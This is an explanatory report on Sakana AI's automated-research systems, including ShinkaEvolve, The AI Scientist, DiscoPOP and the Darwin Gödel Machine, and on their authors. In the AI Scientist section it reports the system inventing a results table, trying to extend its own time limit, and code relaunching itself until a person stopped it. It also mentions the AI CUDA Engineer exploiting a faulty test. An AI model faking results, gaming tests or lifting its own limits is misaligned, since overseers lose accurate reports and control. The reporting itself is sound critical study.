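ShinkaEvolve, also from September 2025, is a more general system for evolving programs. Lange wrote the paper with Yuki Imajuku and Edoardo Cetin. *Shinka* is Japanese for evolution. Lange has said that AlphaEvolve, a similar system from Google DeepMind, partly inspired ShinkaEvolve. According to the paper, such systems often need thousands of attempts to find a good solution, which makes them slow and expensive. ShinkaEvolve is meant to need far fewer, and its code is open.

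The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and provides a way to score the results. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from its archive of earlier programs.
2. It picks an LLM and has it edit the parent, rewrite it or combine it with another program.
3. It rejects the new program if it is too similar to an existing one.
4. It runs and scores the program, then adds it to the archive.

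Always choosing the best program as the parent would leave the search stuck on one idea, while choosing at random would waste attempts on poor programs. One of ShinkaEvolve's methods gives program i a chance proportional to

sᵢ / (1 + Nᵢ),

where sᵢ, between 0 and 1, rises with the program's score and Nᵢ is the number of children it already has. A strong program with s = 0.9 and eight children gets 0.9 / 9 = 0.1. A weaker one with s = 0.6 and one child gets 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, so the system is three times as likely to choose it. The archive also consists of separate groups, or "islands", which makes it harder for one family of programs to take over.

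To find near-duplicates, the system turns each program's text into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to those of earlier programs. If two are very close, a second LLM judges whether the difference matters. Rejecting a program at this stage avoids running it, which helps when a test takes hours, but the LLM call that wrote it has already cost money.

The choice of LLM uses a bandit rule, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler with several machines has to balance playing the best one so far against trying the others in case they pay more. A standard rule of this kind, UCB1, gives each LLM the value

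average reward + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the total number of attempts and n is the number made with that LLM. The LLM with the highest value goes next. Suppose that after 50 attempts, LLM A has an average reward of 0.30 from 40 attempts and B has 0.25 from 10. Their values are about 0.74 and 1.13, so B goes next, because the system knows less about it. As n grows, the second term shrinks and the average counts for more.

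ShinkaEvolve rewards an LLM based on how much its new program improves on earlier ones. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, it was hard to decide which LLM deserved the credit. For example, one LLM may prepare a good idea without raising the score, and another may then get the reward for finishing it. A later version also takes each LLM's price into account.

#### Circle packing and other tests

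ShinkaEvolve's best-known result is for a geometry problem in which 26 circles must fit into a square with sides of length 1, without overlapping, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It reached a sum of about 2.63598 after trying 150 programs, compared with about 2.63586 for AlphaEvolve's published solution. The winning program lays out the circles in a spiral, then adjusts them in small steps, sometimes accepting a worse arrangement because it can lead to a better one later.

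The improvement over AlphaEvolve is less than 0.01%, so the main advance was needing so few attempts. Sakana AI's tests on the same problem indicate that the choice of parents, the rejection of duplicates and the bandit rule all contributed. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less controlled, because its code was not public and the researchers couldn't run both systems with the same LLMs and budget. The program count also excludes rejected attempts and the extra LLM calls used to judge them. Circle packing is also an unusually convenient test problem, because a computer can check an answer quickly and exactly.

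Sakana AI tried the system on three other kinds of problem:

- **Mathematics contests.** In 75 generations, ShinkaEvolve designed a procedure in which an LLM answers in the role of several experts, criticizes the answers and combines them. It beat strong alternatives on AIME, an American contest, and also worked with other years' questions and other LLMs.
- **Programming contests.** It improved programs by ALE-Agent, the company's contest system, by 2.3% on average. One of them would have come second in its contest. The podcast's description lists this as a second place, but the program had not taken part.
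- **Training LLMs.** Some LLMs consist of many "experts", of which only a few process each piece of text, and training has to spread the work among them. After 30 generations the system found a new formula for this. It cut inefficient routing by 5.81% and raised scores by an average of 1.73% over a leading method.

The third result has the clearest link to the RSI Lab's aims because an LLM-based system improved a method for training LLMs. That method was one part of a long process, though, and people had chosen it.

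Outside these tests, ShinkaEvolve helped the team Unagi win the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest by finding better ways to express a problem as a set of true-or-false conditions. Programmers can now call it from coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Sakana AI's new Security Research Group thinks it may be useful for writing rules that detect attacks, where real-world testing is expensive.

### Inventing problems as well as solving them

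After finishing ShinkaEvolve, Lange became more interested in what he calls the "problem problem". A person gives the system a problem and a way to score answers, and the system searches only for solutions to that problem, even though solving it may first require inventing another.

His example was AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which uses 48 multiplications of numbers instead of the 49 in an older method. The saving grows with larger matrices, because they can be split repeatedly into 4 × 4 arrangements of blocks. At a size of 1,024 × 1,024 this takes five rounds, so the count falls from 49⁵ to 48⁵, or by about 10%. A person had to see that the small problem was worth solving because it helped with the large one.

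Lange wants systems that develop problems and solutions together, and keep producing new ones for years. He pointed to Schmidhuber's PowerPlay and to POET, by Jeff Clune and others. POET evolves obstacle courses along with the simulated walkers that cross them, so the courses get harder as the walkers improve. Lange thinks the approach could extend to science, at least where a simulator can test the results. According to the podcast's description, ShinkaEvolve already tries to invent problems, but Sakana AI presents this as a future extension.

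Tim Scarfe, the podcast's host, doubted that such a system would escape its designers' ideas. Even in POET, people wrote the code that makes the courses harder. He also called LLMs "parasitic on their starting conditions", saying that when left to run by themselves, they go a few steps from their instructions and then produce nothing new.

Lange replied that people don't foresee everything that follows from what they design, so an LLM may find something simply because nobody had thought of it. He also relies on the researcher Kenneth Stanley's idea of stepping stones, which is that a result that looks useless now may be necessary for a later discovery. On this view, evolution can achieve a lot by combining existing pieces usefully, without having to go beyond everything known.

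The circle-packing program supports his point because it combines familiar techniques into a better solution than earlier ones. It doesn't resolve Scarfe's main doubt, because people supplied both the problem and the score. A system that can exploit a faulty test, as the AI CUDA Engineer did, might also learn to invent problems that are easy to score well on, so someone still has to decide which problems are worth solving.

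Lange doesn't claim that current systems have solved this. In the interview, he described The AI Scientist as more of a co-pilot than an independent researcher, and expected people to steer such systems and check their results. Sakana AI reported that at the symposium in October 2026, he compared many automated research systems to "hyperparameter tuning on steroids". He said they can rewrite code but explore a narrower range of ideas than people do. He wants them to explore without a fixed target, as the company's Frontier Intelligence Group does.

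One obstacle is that LLMs see little of the trial and error behind research in their training. Lange estimated that it makes up 80% of his own research and never reaches the final paper. He suggested teaching LLMs the scientific method more explicitly, drawing on Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to prove their theories wrong. He also expects research to remain a group activity that includes people, which raises the question of how to share resources and credit between people and many AI systems.

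Lange argued against stopping AI progress and in favor of using AI to develop AI safely. Automated researchers could, for example, study how models work internally or monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This could greatly increase the amount of safety research. But the research would need tests harder to cheat than those of February 2025, because a wrong result about safety may be much harder to notice than a slow kernel.

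## Who wrote The AI Scientist, and which researchers have left Sakana AI?

The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's best-known project, had three lead authors when it first appeared in August 2024. Lange was the only regular Sakana AI employee among them. Chris Lu was an intern from the University of Oxford, and Cong Lu worked at the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research center.

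### How the system works

The AI Scientist uses LLMs to take a machine-learning project from the first idea to a finished paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, described a first version that needs a template, which is a small working experiment that a person has written in advance. It then works in four steps:

1. An LLM proposes ideas and searches a database of papers, so that it can discard any idea too close to existing work.
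2. A coding assistant changes the template to run the experiments. If the code fails, the assistant receives the error message and tries again, up to four times.
3. The assistant fills in a blank conference paper from its notes and charts, then searches for references.
4. Another LLM reviews the paper, following a major conference's guidelines.

Each paper cost less than $15. Lu and colleagues advised readers to treat the papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take the results at face value. An early version sometimes invented a whole table of results because its instructions called for experiments it had not run. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, its code kept relaunching itself until a person intervened.

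Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed the template in *The AI Scientist-v2*. The second version starts from a broad topic, searches the literature while it is still forming ideas, and writes its own code. The first version built each experiment on the one before, but the second runs several variants at once. It marks any that crash or produce unclear charts as faulty, then repairs a faulty variant or improves a working one.

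This search has four stages: building a basic prototype, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove parts of a method to see how much each matters. After each stage, an LLM picks the best variant to start the next one. The system also repeats the chosen experiments with different random numbers to measure how much the results vary. Producing one paper takes from several hours to about 15 hours.

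### The workshop test

With the organizers' permission, the researchers then submitted three manuscripts generated by the second version to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One manuscript scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short of the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper after the review, as it had agreed in advance.

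That paper tested a change to training meant to help a network combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that the change didn't help. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, which could make the results unreliable. They also found a chart that contradicted the text. In one of the two reviews they published, the reviewer gave the paper a 6, but with a confidence rating that means the reviewer quite likely didn't understand central parts of it.

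Nobody edited the manuscripts, but the researchers chose which to submit. The system produced about 40 ideas, and they picked three. It ran each of those several times, and they picked the best manuscript from each set. The test therefore shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so three typical papers would have yielded about two acceptances. The main conference accepted 32%, and the team thought none of the three manuscripts was good enough for it.

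### The *Nature* paper and its automated reviewer

In March 2026, Lu, Lu and colleagues covered both versions and the workshop test in one *Nature* paper, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. They also reported that newer LLMs and larger budgets for experiments produce better papers. Both findings rely on the Automated Reviewer, an improved version of the 2024 LLM reviewer.

The researchers checked this reviewer against real conference decisions, using

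balanced accuracy = ½ (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects).

For papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the LLM's training data, the Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of the papers the conference had accepted and rejected 48% of those it had rejected, for an average of about 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier experiment at another conference, where two committees judged the same papers, but they accepted only 48% of the papers the other committee had accepted and rejected 83% of those it had rejected.

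Sakana AI calls the improvement with newer LLMs a "clear scaling law". The trend is statistically strong, but the LLM's release date explains only about half the variation in scores. A lenient LLM reviewer may also give papers higher scores for looking better when the underlying research has improved less.

### An independent test

The most detailed outside criticism concerns the first version. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, gave it a problem from their own field, making film recommendations with less energy. They supplied two ideas and the system added ten. It classed all 12 as new, although several were well known.

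Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the system planned to compare four values of a setting but used the same value every time. It also did not rerun the standard method for comparison, so the new method appeared to achieve something that was impossible by design. Another manuscript presented a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of energy efficiency, although memory use rose.

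Beel and colleagues compared the manuscripts to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but were impressed by how little each one cost. The seven manuscripts cost $42 in LLM fees and took about 25 hours of human work, including 15 hours to write the template.

They also tried the original LLM reviewer on ten human-written papers, five that a conference had accepted and five it had rejected. The LLM rejected nine, including at least four of the accepted papers. Ten papers is a small sample, but this reviewer seems to have been too strict, whereas the later Automated Reviewer is lenient.

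The test used one dataset, one template and one LLM, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so its failure rates may not hold elsewhere. The later work addresses some of the criticism. The second version needs no template, must run successfully on at least two datasets before its main experiments, and repeats its best experiments. The researchers also checked the new reviewer on far more papers.

The *Nature* paper still lists faulty code and inaccurate citations among the common failures. The overlapping data in the workshop paper is the kind of mistake Beel and colleagues had found, in which the code runs and the results look plausible but the comparison is unsound. In both cases, people found the error by examining the code.

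### The authors and their employers

The three main papers list the authors' institutions as follows.

| Author | First preprint (August 2024) | Second version (April 2025) | *Nature* paper (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Lu | Sakana AI, Oxford | Oxford | Sakana AI, Oxford |
| Cong Lu | UBC, Vector Institute | Sakana AI, UBC, Vector Institute | Sakana AI, UBC, Vector Institute |
| Robert Lange | Sakana AI | Sakana AI | Sakana AI |
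| Yutaro Yamada | Not an author | Sakana AI | Sakana AI |
| Shengran Hu | Not an author | Sakana AI, UBC, Vector Institute | Sakana AI, UBC, Vector Institute |
| Jakob Foerster | Oxford | Oxford | Oxford |
| Jeff Clune | UBC, Vector Institute | UBC, Vector Institute | UBC, Vector Institute |
| David Ha | Sakana AI | Sakana AI | Sakana AI |

The first four are the *Nature* paper's equal first contributors. According to its contribution statement, Chris Lu conceived the original idea and structure, built the first working system and led the development of the template version. Cong Lu contributed original ideas, including the use of a coding assistant to run the experiments, and wrote core parts of the code. Lange designed the Automated Reviewer, wrote core parts of it and organized the communication with the workshop. Yamada wrote the tree search and the version without templates. An intern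 and a researcher at a Canadian university therefore did much of the early work, while Sakana AI's staff had a larger part in the second version.

A paper's affiliations often record where people were when they did the work, rather than where they work now. Chris Lu had been at OpenAI for six months when the second paper listed him only under Oxford, and for well over a year when *Nature* listed him under Sakana AI and Oxford. The *Nature* paper's note on competing interests describes Ha, Lange, Yamada, Hu and both Lus as "employees of or consultants for Sakana AI", without specifying which are employees and which are consultants.

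Hu was a doctoral student at UBC in March 2026, according to UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, and so was studying while holding some position at Sakana AI.

Foerster and Clune were outside co-authors throughout. Clune's CV lists no post at Sakana AI, and according to the *Nature* paper, the company doesn't pay him. In January 2026 he co-founded Recursive, a start-up that competes with the RSI Lab in trying to build self-improving AI, but he didn't leave Sakana AI to do so.

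### Chris Lu and DiscoPOP

Chris Lu graduated from UC Berkeley, worked at the robotics company Covariant and began a doctorate at Oxford under Foerster in October 2021, according to a copy of Lu's personal website. In 2022 he interned with DeepMind's Discovery team, as Lange had, and he co-wrote Lange's paper on learned evolution strategies. In 2023 he released PureJaxRL, a JAX library that makes reinforcement learning much faster. His internship at Sakana AI began in May 2024.

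A month later came Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, who had an LLM invent new ways to train LLMs. The work was a collaboration with Oxford and Cambridge, and Lange was one of its senior authors. It concerned preference training, in which a model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favor the one that people preferred. Training needs an objective, a formula for the error it should reduce. Here the formula depends on

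ρ = log [π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)] − log [π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)],

where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the other one, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model gives an answer now and gave it before this training. If ρ is positive, training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. The usual objective, DPO, is log(1 + e^(−βρ)), where β is a constant.

The researchers showed GPT-4 several known objectives with their scores and asked it to write a new one as code. A program checked that the code worked, used it to train a model with 7 billion weights, and scored that model on a conversation test. GPT-4 then saw the score and proposed another objective. After about 100 of these, the researchers tested the best ones on other tasks and chose one that they named DiscoPOP:

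(1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + s · e^(−βρ).

The weight s lies between 0 and 1 and rises with ρ. The objective is therefore close to DPO for pairs the model still gets wrong, and shifts to a plain exponential for pairs it gets right. It combines two known formulas, much like the useful recombination that Lange expects from evolution.

The further tests turned out to be necessary, because the objective that scored highest in the search did slightly worse than DPO on a second test. It scored 7.98 out of 10 in the search, against 7.89 for DPO, but on the second test its model's answers beat GPT-4's 10.7% of the time, against 11.2% for DPO. DiscoPOP scored only 7.92 in the search but won 13.2% of the time on the second test. Each percentage has a standard error of about one point, so DiscoPOP's two-point lead over DPO is encouraging but not conclusive.

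Chris Lu joined OpenAI full-time in October 2024, two months after the first AI Scientist paper. He had been an intern at Sakana AI, not a permanent employee.

### Cong Lu and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Cong Lu studied mathematics and computer science at Oxford and stayed for a doctorate under Michael Osborne and Yee Whye Teh, according to his Oxford profile. The first AI Scientist paper does not list Sakana AI as one of his affiliations. From April 2025, his papers with the company list it alongside UBC and the Vector Institute, so he evidently held some position at Sakana AI, as an employee or a consultant. The position probably began between the first AI Scientist paper and April 2025, and it was probably not his only job. His exact role, its dates and his current employer are unconfirmed.

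His other main project with Sakana AI was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves its own code. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

The machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of an LLM and a short program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round it does the following:

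1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few children. ShinkaEvolve later used a similar rule.
2. The parent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

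After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, while the first agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better editing tools and ways for the agent to review its own work.

Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler versions. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improved agents could not help make further improvements. In the other, the machine always modified its latest agent and kept no archive. The full system beat both, which suggests that self-modification and the archive each contributed.

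However, the machine improved only the program around the LLM. The LLM itself and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed, whereas the RSI Lab also wants AI to help build the model. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because the machine used the same benchmarks to select agents and to measure progress, but the researchers found that the improvements carried over to other LLMs and benchmarks.

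The Darwin Gödel Machine had two first authors, Jenny Zhang and Shengran Hu, both at UBC, and two senior authors, Lange and Clune. Sakana AI now presents it and DiscoPOP as forerunners of the RSI Lab. University researchers were first authors on both papers, so the people who did that work may not be at the lab now.

### Yutaro Yamada and other possible departures

Yamada is the first-named author of the second AI Scientist paper. He wrote the tree search, ran the system, read many of its papers and helped choose the workshop submissions. His current post is unconfirmed. The *Nature* paper lists him under Sakana AI but gives a private e-mail address for him. This is weak evidence that he has left, since Clune also gave a private address and is still a professor at UBC.

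The latest confirmed roles of founding team members Tang, Clanuwat, Shing and Sun date from 2025 or earlier, but that doesn't mean any of them has left. Whether anyone else has resigned from the research staff is also unconfirmed.
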